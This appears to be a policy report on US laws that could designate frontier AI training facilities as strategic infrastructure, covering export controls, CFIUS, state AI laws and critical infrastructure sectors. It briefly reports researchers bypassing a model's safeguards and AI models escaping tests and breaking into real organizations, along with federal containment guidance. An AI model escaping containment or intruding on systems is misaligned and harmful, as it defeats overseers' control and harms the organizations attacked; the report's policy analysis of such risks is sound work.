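# Legal designations for AI compute as strategic infrastructure, and what each would require

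## What counts as a frontier training facility, and what does a legal designation do?

A frontier training facility is a data center, or a group of linked data centers, that a company uses to train the most capable AI models. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it uses many thousands of specialized chips, called accelerators, for weeks or months. A legal designation is an official act, or a definition in a statute, that places a facility, a company or a whole sector under a particular set of rules. Governments have designated ports, power grids, pipelines and telephone networks for decades, and some have begun to designate data centers. In the United States, several existing laws could apply to frontier training facilities, and they differ a good deal in whom they bind and what they require.

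The sites are few and very large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks 99 AI data centers through satellite images and permits, ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with computing equipment that can draw 1,246 megawatts, enough to power a city the size of San Diego. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, is second at 1,037 megawatts, and Oracle's site at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, is third at 824.

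### Where one facility ends

Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb), run AI hardware, and share a hardware owner or facility operator, even if they are not networked together. This works for a database, but a legal definition is harder to write because companies may have reasons to stay outside it and because the sites keep changing. OpenAI planned to expand at Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and then moved the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's US sites. Microsoft has since partnered with the Abilene site's developer for 900 megawatts next door. Whether the two sites count as one facility or two depends on whether the definition goes by the developer or by the company whose computers fill the buildings.

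The reach of a threshold in megawatts depends on whether it counts total site power or only the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that total site power, which includes cooling, is typically about 1.3 times equipment power. At that ratio, Abilene's 824 megawatts of equipment mean roughly 1.07 gigawatts for the whole site, so a one-gigawatt threshold would cover Abilene only if it counted total power.

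A facility's use is harder to establish than its size. The same accelerators can train a model one month and answer customers' questions (inference) the next. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). So a definition based on actual training could stop covering a site when the company changes its schedule, while one based on the capacity to train would cover some sites that have never trained a frontier model. Capacity is probably the easier test to enforce, since outsiders can estimate it from the cooling equipment on the roof.

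### The layers of a training site

A training site has six layers: the land and building, the power supply, the chips and network, the operator (the company that runs the computers), the tenant (the AI company that trains models on them) and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One company could hold all six, but usually several companies share them, so a designation that binds the holder of one layer can leave the others uncovered.

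Abilene shows how far the split can go. Lancium, a data center developer, leases out the 900-acre site and provides its power infrastructure, as the property trade outlet Bisnow describes in *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* (2025). Another developer, Crusoe, is putting up the buildings through a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for the second phase. Oracle rents the buildings and owns the hardware in them. OpenAI uses the hardware. (Bisnow calls Oracle the tenant and OpenAI the end user, because Oracle is the one paying rent on the buildings. Under the definitions above, Oracle is the operator and OpenAI the tenant.)

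Power arrangements vary most from site to site. The utility DTE Energy will supply all the power for OpenAI's planned site in Saline Township, Michigan, while at least three of OpenAI's seven US sites will use on-site gas plants. Even a company that owns its chips may share ownership of its power plant. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a joint venture was to own about 900 megawatts of gas turbines for Colossus 2, with the turbine company Solaris holding 50.1% and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) holding 49.9%.

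Five very large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google and Meta train models on hardware they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, sometimes from a competitor. SpaceX, for example, now rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. The legal owner of the chips may also be a company with no technical role. In May 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold one set of assets and the loans against them. It would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026).

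Cost explains much of this. The largest AI developers now plan sites that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). This reliance on leasing may not last, as Anthropic also disclosed plans in its IPO filing to set up its own data centers (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

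The tenant owns the model weights, but they sit on the operator's machines. During training, the accelerators' memory and nearby storage systems hold copies. A tenant at a site like Abilene therefore depends on another company's guards, technicians and network engineers to protect its most valuable asset.

### Why governments care

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported AWS's statement that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and in some places water from fire suppression did further damage. According to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the UAE strike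 the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes, saying it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

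These were general cloud sites, and most customers recovered by moving to other regions. Losing a training campus might be harder to recover from, because a company could not easily find hundreds of thousands of free accelerators on one network elsewhere. A company that keeps copies of its weights off site would still have the model, though it would lose time and hardware.

The strikes are also a poor argument for some kinds of designation. Chan notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles, and no plausible security rule for a private company would change that. A site's location also matters, because no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, US-linked AI infrastructure abroad, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), an advocacy report that favors designation.

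The damage from stolen model weights cannot be repaired by rebuilding. Whoever copies the weights has the model, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could work through a bribed technician, a compromised supplier or a remote intrusion. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, adds foreign investors and customers to the possible routes into a data center.

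Cyber and physical risks overlap because some cyberattacks do physical harm. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and the affected stores had to throw out stock. Data centers also depend on cooling controls.

### Four things a designation can do

People who call for governments to "designate" AI data centers can mean quite different things.

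The mildest designation is a sector label, in which a government puts an industry on an official list and assigns an agency to work with it. In June 2026, the US list of critical infrastructure (roughly, systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country) had sixteen sectors, none specific to data centers. A label mainly organizes the government's own work, and other law determines whether companies have any obligations.

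A designation can also take effect through a statute. Congress writes a definition, and any company that fits it acquires duties, sometimes without an official having to name the company. Who is covered then depends on the wording, including how it treats megawatts, neighboring plots, and training versus inference. If the statute covers whoever "owns or operates" a facility, for instance, a tenant may be able to argue that it does neither.

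When the government buys a service or grants a license, it can attach conditions, which the company accepts by consent, at least formally. For example, cloud companies that want to host federal agencies' systems must meet the security requirements of a program called FedRAMP. Such conditions don't apply to a company that neither sells to the government nor needs its permission. Companies that accept them can extend them to suppliers and landlords by writing the same terms into their agreements.

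Emergency powers let officials give orders when certain conditions hold, such as a threat to national defense. They may go unused for years, during which a company may notice no effect. The best-known American example is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require suppliers to put its orders ahead of other work.

The American Security Project's proposals cover all of these. It wants the president to make AI data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, and it wants a 2022 statute on cyber incident reporting to cover them. As an alternative to the new sector, it offers a House bill that would extend Defense Production Act authority to designated AI projects. The two are poor substitutes, because the new sector would give data centers a lead agency but would not by itself give anyone new powers to issue orders, while the bill would supply powers but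 would not obviously create a lead agency. They also use different thresholds to define AI infrastructure, so they would not cover the same sites.

### Three kinds of duty

Whatever the legal route, the duties that follow are of three kinds.

Security duties specify what someone must protect and how. At a training site, they might require background checks for technicians who can reach the racks, limits on how much data can leave the network, or backup power. Security duties to keep the site running and to keep the weights secret protect different layers and can conflict. For example, storing extra copies of the weights at other sites helps a company recover from a fire but also creates more places from which they could be stolen.

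Reporting duties set out what someone must disclose, to whom and by when. Some cover events, such as an intrusion, and others cover ongoing facts about a site, such as who owns it or how much computing capacity it has. Such facts can be hard to establish from outside. Epoch AI's analysts can identify cooling equipment from the air and still be unsure who owns the chips inside or who uses them.

Under oversight duties, a company may have to admit inspectors, submit a plan before it opens a site, obey a directive or pay a fine. Without some oversight, compliance with a security duty depends on the company's good will, or on a customer or insurer with a reason to check.

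The law has to assign each kind of duty to someone. If an intruder copies a model's weights, the operator may see unusual network traffic, but only the tenant can identify the files, so a rule that requires only one of them to report may produce an incomplete report.

### The example campus

The example campus is invented, with round numbers, so that the same facts can be set against every regime. It has 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and cost $40 billion, including $30 billion for chips and servers. It holds 500,000 accelerators, each rated at 10^15 operations per second. A developer owns the land and buildings. A cloud company owns and operates the computers, and a single AI company rents all of them to train its models. The campus takes its power from the grid, which makes it a large load, meaning an electricity customer big enough to affect the system around it. Nobody there does classified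 work.

| Layer | Abilene, Texas | Example campus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and building | Lancium leases out the land; a joint venture led by Crusoe builds on it | Developer |
| Power supply | On-site gas and the grid | The grid |
| Chips and network | Oracle | Cloud company |
| Operator | Oracle | Cloud company |
| Tenant | OpenAI | AI company |
| Model weights | OpenAI | AI company |

The costs are realistic, if slightly low. Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated as much as $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. These figures fit only if the gigawatt refers to equipment power. Cooling and other overheads would bring the whole campus to about 1.3 gigawatts.

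The example campus has about as many accelerators as Abilene, where Crusoe (2025) planned for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips in each of eight buildings, or 400,000 in all. At full rated speed, the example campus can perform 5 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 4.3 × 10^25 in a day, though real training runs achieve only part of that. This is slow for a one-gigawatt campus by late-2026 standards. Each of its accelerators roughly matches an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses for comparison, while Abilene has the equivalent of about a million H100s and uses less power. A rule that covers the example campus because of its computing speed would therefore also cover Abilene.

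## What security and reporting rules bind a training facility today?

The example campus already falls under several federal and state rules, though none were written to protect training sites. Most apply only in specific cases, such as when a foreign investor buys a stake or the operator ships chips abroad. A campus with American owners, customers and staff would have very few federal obligations.

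### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury Department, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can clear a deal, negotiate security conditions or recommend that the president block it. CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of a US business, whatever its industry. It can also review some smaller stakes that come with a board seat or access to technical information, but only in certain kinds of business, including critical infrastructure.

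For this purpose CFIUS uses its own list, in regulations dating from 2020, rather than the list of sixteen sectors. It pairs types of infrastructure with the functions a company must perform to count. The list includes data centers at the landing points of submarine cables, but not data centers in general. The example campus would therefore not qualify if it stands inland, although a small data center beside a cable station would.

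CFIUS can review foreign purchases and leases of land near listed military installations or inside covered ports, so WilmerHale advises developers to check whether a site is in one of these areas. Ordinary loans generally fall outside CFIUS review, and so would much of the debt that pays for chips.

When CFIUS attaches conditions, they can be strict. An agreement might limit who may enter the site, require a government-approved security officer and provide for regular audits. These conditions depend on a foreign deal, so a campus with the same chips and weights but only domestic funding would face none of them.

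### Chips and remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on advanced chips. A US operator that buys accelerators and uses them in the United States does not need an export license. It may need one to resell them abroad, and the buyer's address does not settle the matter. In guidance of May 31, 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarized, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the receiving office is. (The same goes for Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.)

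For years this left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent the chips in someone else's data center without importing any. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 addresses that. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in those countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. If the example campus's accelerators are rated for 16-bit arithmetic, each scores 16,000, so 750 of the campus's 500,000 accelerators are enough to reach the threshold.

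The rule probably does not cover the example campus. It applies to exports, reexports and "in-country transfers", which in export law means transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that an American operator buys and uses in the United States undergoes none of these. BIS (2026) described the target as remote computing through data centers in third countries, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) also refers to foreign data center activities. A Chinese company that rented a thousand accelerators on the campus might therefore not trigger the rule, although other export rules, such as those on military end uses, could still apply.

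The rule would affect the operator through its sites abroad. Sites that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The threshold also counts computing power across "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Epoch AI's database groups facilities by distance and ownership, so its count can differ from the one under the BIS rule. For example, two halls on one plot with separate networks are one data center in Epoch AI's database but perhaps two under the BIS rule. Two connected campuses on different continents could be one data center under the BIS rule.

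The same rule formally removed an export control classification for certain model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce. The export control list now has no entry specific to weights.

### Personal data

The Justice Department's Data Security Program restricts deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data, and for health records it is 10,000 people. The program bans some deals outright and allows others, including employment, vendor and investment agreements, if the company meets security requirements from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

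If the tenant's training data includes the health records of 50,000 Americans and the cloud company wants to hire a contractor based in China to maintain the storage systems, the program would require specific protections, such as access controls and encryption. This is one of the few current rules on how to secure systems inside a data center, but its purpose is to protect the people in the records. The model's weights are not covered data, even though they are worth far more to a thief.

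### State laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The example campus would pass that threshold in about 2.3 days at full rated speed, or in about a week at a third of that speed. The Act's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and almost any company renting the whole campus would earn that much.

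As enacted, the law requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the tenant's promises enforceable, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so if a foreign intelligence service copied the tenant's best model, the tenant would probably not have to report it under this rule.

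New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Under the version agreed at signing, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws bind the company that develops the model, and the cloud company that runs the machines has no duties under either unless it also trains its own frontier models. Their future is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

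### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for designation as "covered frontier models". The order has no equivalent designation for the facilities where companies train them.

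Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The online law journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement because the order invoked no statute allowing it.

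The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### The export-control letter

Ten days after the order, on June 12, a letter from Commerce barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce sent the letter because of a report that Amazon researchers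 had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for some export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. Applying one to a model that people use over the internet was new, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis uncertain. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. Under export rules, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology, and users who prompt the model never see its weights or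 code.

Commerce's best counterargument may be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. According to the essay, however, export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The mere possibility of extraction has therefore not been enough to make sharing software an export before.

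The argument is much weaker for the weights, because the essay accepts that giving a foreign national access to them probably is a release. So a letter of this kind could immediately require the tenant at the example campus, and perhaps the cloud company too, to keep foreign engineers away from systems that hold the weights.

Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Commerce on June 18 whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export control statute sets out for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

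Commerce first restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Commerce then lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access on July 1. In return, Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement and gave no criteria for doing so.

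### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps say the program requires government approval in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, made the case at length. Its main evidence beyond the Anthropic letter is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and launched it broadly after the administration approved it in July. The article argues that such a request is hard to refuse two weeks after the government has taken a competitor's models offline.

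This seems to describe that summer accurately. Two models did need a license, and for a third the company waited for permission that no statute required. But it overstates the law, because a developer that ignored a request would not break any published rule, and a court might well have rejected the June letter. The article accepts that some government action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress create a power to restrict models temporarily, with disclosure and judicial review.

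For a training site, the more important limit is that these rules only cover who may use a finished model. The tenant could have kept training throughout the 18 days, provided its foreign staff stayed away from the two models. A real licensing system might also have assessed how well the company guarded the weights, but the published terms set no standard for that.

### Guidance and commitments

In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department AI center published voluntary guidance on securing the environments in which companies test frontier models. That summer, models from several companies had escaped from tests and broken into real organizations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The guidance recommends technical limits on what a model under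 test can reach, monitoring that does not rely only on other AI systems, outside auditors, and written policies on when to shut a test down.

Much of this advice concerns the host machines and the network, which belong to the cloud company at the example campus, but it is addressed to AI developers. Its purpose is to contain a model, though some of the same controls would also make the weights harder to steal.

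In early December the White House announced that AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These commitments, made by agreement, also concern the models more than the sites.

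### What the campus owes, layer by layer

| Layer | What applies now | What these rules leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and building | CFIUS review of foreign buyers and of sensitive locations | Guards, fences, staff vetting |
| Power supply | CFIUS review if a foreign investor buys in | Backup power, security of control systems |
| Chips and network | Export licenses if chips go abroad | Network security, any count of the chips |
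| Operator | Data Security Program, if foreign access to bulk personal data is possible | Duty to report an intrusion |
| Tenant | California's framework and incident reports; voluntary federal testing | Duty to report most thefts of weights |
| Model weights | California's published security practices; a Commerce letter, if one arrives | Any minimum level of protection |

Suppose an intruder enters a training facility through the cloud company's maintenance network and copies a model's weights. If the cloud company's shares trade on a US exchange, securities rules require it to disclose the incident to investors once it judges the incident material. A 2022 federal law on cyber incidents may also require a report to CISA, depending on whom its rules cover. Otherwise, neither the cloud company nor the AI developer would have to tell the government unless someone got hurt or a contract, such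 as a defense contract, required it.

These rules also do not require anyone to tell the federal government that the campus exists, how much computing power it has or who is renting it. Officials could learn a good deal from permits and satellite images, as Epoch AI does, but the rules give them no right to go inside and check.

The most detailed security obligations at the campus are probably in the contract between the cloud company and the AI company. WilmerHale advises developers to allocate security duties by contract. The AI company has a strong commercial reason to ask for good protection, but it will pay only up to what the weights are worth to it, and a theft could harm the country more than it harms the company.

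## What would critical infrastructure status change in the United States?

A common proposal for closing these gaps is to make AI data centers, or AI as a whole, a critical infrastructure sector. A president could do this with one memorandum. The example campus would gain a lead agency, some free services and possibly better warnings about foreign spies, but the label itself would not impose any security standard.

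### The definition

Federal agencies use the term "critical infrastructure" more loosely than the statute defines it. Congress wrote the statutory definition, 42 U.S.C. 5195c, soon after the September 11, 2001 attacks. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

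No official has to certify that an asset meets this definition. The definition matters when another law uses it or a similar one. For example, federal sentencing guidelines allow harsher sentences for hackers who intended to interfere significantly with critical infrastructure, and the judge decides whether the target qualifies. A prosecutor could argue today that the example campus qualifies.

The definition fits threats that would incapacitate a training site, such as a drone strike or a long blackout, better than it fits the theft of model weights. It concerns the harm from losing an asset, and a tenant whose weights are copied still has a working copy. Advocates can reply that the thief might use the model to attack other infrastructure, but that harm would not come from the tenant losing the model.

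Officials have also struggled to apply the definition site by site. In the years after 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states to nominate assets for a national database. It grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a report by Congress's own policy analysts. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually. (Anyone counting data centers has the same problem.)

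A later, stricter list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. After 2009, DHS ranked nominations by deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security. Losing the example campus would probably kill few people and require no mass evacuation, so its nomination would depend on economic loss and effects on national security.

### How sectors are made

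Most people who talk about critical infrastructure mean the official list of sectors. Presidents have drawn up this list mainly by order and directive, without a vote in Congress. The Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least 12 changes to the list since 1996 in a review that Congress had ordered. In 2008 the secretary of homeland security added critical manufacturing under a power that President George W. Bush had delegated. In 2017 the department made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector.

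The current list of critical infrastructure sectors comes from the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which Biden signed on April 30, 2024. It kept the sixteen existing sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear, transportation, and water.

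Each sector has a sector risk management agency, the federal agency that works with its companies. CISA leads eight sectors by itself, and other departments lead those closest to their work, such as the Department of Energy for energy. A 2021 statute makes these agencies responsible for assessing their sectors' risks, recommending security measures, sharing threat information, helping with incidents and taking part in exercises. These duties do not include the power to give companies orders. Federal law requires Congress's auditors to report on the agencies' performance. In 2023 the auditors found that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures to track whether its efforts worked.

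NSM-22 also told CISA to identify systemically important entities, meaning organizations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" infrastructure whose disruption could cause cascading national harm. Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported that the list of these entities replaced an older one known as Section 9. The new list had fewer than 500 names, and officials said they would not publish it, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

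This list may matter more for AI than the sectors do. Because it names organizations, CISA could add the cloud company at the example campus without waiting for a new sector, and may already have added some of the large cloud providers. The words "otherwise control" might also cover the AI company, which rents all the machines rather than owning them. Listed companies get priority for federal help, and officials said in 2024 that they would look at these companies in particular when considering minimum cybersecurity standards.

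### Does the 2024 memorandum still stand?

Existing federal critical infrastructure policy probably still applies for now. In March 2025 the White House ordered the national security adviser to review all of it within 180 days and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. That deadline passed in September 2025, and the Congressional Research Service had found no replacement as of March 2026.

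The White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, makes a change look likely. It states that the "all-hazards" approach, which plans for storms, accidents and attacks together, "has reached the limit of its utility." NSM-22 takes that approach, but the strategy does not repeal it, and press coverage in August 2026 still counted sixteen sectors.

If NSM-22 were rescinded, the sector agencies' duties would survive because they are in statute, but the list of systemically important entities would probably lose its legal basis. The 2025 order also calls for states to do more of the preparedness work, which suits training sites poorly because their most capable adversaries are foreign governments.

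### Where data centers fall now

Data centers span two existing critical infrastructure sectors. The information technology sector covers hardware makers, software developers and service providers, and the communications sector covers wired, wireless and satellite networks. A data center full of rented servers belongs mainly to information technology, while the fiber that connects it belongs to communications.

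In late April 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on whether data centers should become a critical infrastructure sector. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said in prepared remarks quoted by ClearanceJobs that the current framework does not make clear "which federal agency is responsible for understanding the risk." On paper, CISA is responsible for at least the computers, because it leads both the information technology and communications sectors. It is harder to divide responsibility between CISA and the Department of Energy, which leads the energy sector that powers the data centers.

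Ogles's complaint is stronger in practice. The information technology sector is so broad that a sector-wide risk assessment may contain little about the problems of a training campus, such as the theft of model weights or the months it can take to replace a large electrical transformer.

Coverage of the hearing also stressed that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the cloud market, so an outage at one of them could spread to hospitals and banks. That is a reason to protect general cloud sites, but it applies less to the example campus, which serves one customer, or to Abilene, which Oracle operates.

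### What the label carries

Critical infrastructure companies can get federal help, often free. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence. CISA has also offered vulnerability scanning and visits from security advisers. When companies share information about weaknesses with DHS in good faith, a 2002 law protects its confidentiality.

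The intelligence is probably most useful to a training site. The government declassified warnings for infrastructure companies before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Officials later gave classified briefings to staff with clearances about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had positioned itself inside American networks. If someone copied the weights at the example campus, a tip from an intelligence agency could be the tenant's only warning.

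However, the cloud company can already ask for most of this as a member of the information technology sector, and the AI company, as a software developer, has a good claim to membership too. A separate sector would mainly bring more attention from agencies. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that designation puts an industry in a special category and affects how agencies spend limited resources. If those resources do not grow, more attention to AI companies would mean less for others, such as water utilities.

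Critical infrastructure status does not itself impose security standards. NSM-22 made minimum requirements a goal and required the sector agencies to check whether existing rules were good enough. But agencies had to carry out the memorandum within existing law, and a presidential memorandum cannot create a power to fine companies. Sectors with binding rules get them from other statutes. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and enforces security rules for them.

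Critical infrastructure status does little by itself, as the chemical industry shows. CISA used to enforce anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities under a separate program, which lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill. Chemicals are still one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA is still the lead agency, but it can now only encourage plants to keep their security measures.

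Sector membership triggers a few legal duties. The main one comes from a 2022 law that will require certain companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency finishes its rules.

### The councils

A sector's day-to-day work happens in a sector coordinating council, which companies organize and run, and a government council, which the lead agency chairs. From 2006 the two met under a DHS body, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which exempted their joint meetings from the usual federal rules on open meetings and public records.

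DHS abolished that body in March 2025, along with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Companies could still meet, but without the promise of confidentiality. In July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR-CI) replaced the abolished body. According to press reports from early 2026, summarized by the Congressional Research Service, the plan for ANCHOR-CI would modify the old liability protections and allow "wider latitude" for open meetings and records.

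The councils' level of confidentiality would matter a great deal to an AI sector, because its members would be a few direct competitors, some of which rent computers from each other. An AI company is unlikely to describe a security weakness if the minutes may become public or if the sales team of a competitor that rents it computers may hear about it.

The record of the older councils is mixed. A 2013 study found strong communities of interest in fewer than half of the sixteen sectors, mostly where a trade association already existed and members faced a specific threat. The food industry's information-sharing center closed in 2008 because too few companies used it. The space industry founded its own center in 2019, although it is not one of the sixteen sectors. Frontier AI companies are few and face a specific threat, so a council might work well for them, but they could also start one without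 presidential action.

### Would AI compute pass the test?

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the most detailed case for a new sector, *The Invisible Backbone*. The group asks the president to designate the whole AI industry, including model developers, data centers, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The sector would also include outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as on-site power plants and the fiber between data centers. It would be much wider than the American Security Project's proposed data center sector.

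The proposal applies a test that CISA set out in the 2021 Department of Homeland Security review. CISA's version has five questions, and the advocacy group merges two of them to make four:

| Question | AI compute as a whole | Frontier training facilities alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a coherent set of assets with a common function? | Yes | Doubtful, since sites switch between training and inference |
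| Could disruption cause debilitating harm? | Probably | Probably not in the short run |
| Do existing arrangements leave risks unaddressed? | Yes | Yes, above all theft of weights |
| Do the companies need a partnership beyond those they have? | Arguable | Arguable |

If every answer is yes, CISA should recommend the sector. The department describes this as a deliberation among agencies and companies with no fixed formula. The president makes the final decision.

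The question about harm is the hardest for training sites. Most of the evidence in *The Invisible Backbone* concerns people using finished models. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week, and reports that the military has used AI for targeting in Iran. If the example campus went offline, none of those users would notice, because the models they use run elsewhere, but the tenant's next model would be late. A delay of several months could matter for national security if a rival were close behind, but this harm is slower and more speculative than the harm from a power grid failure.

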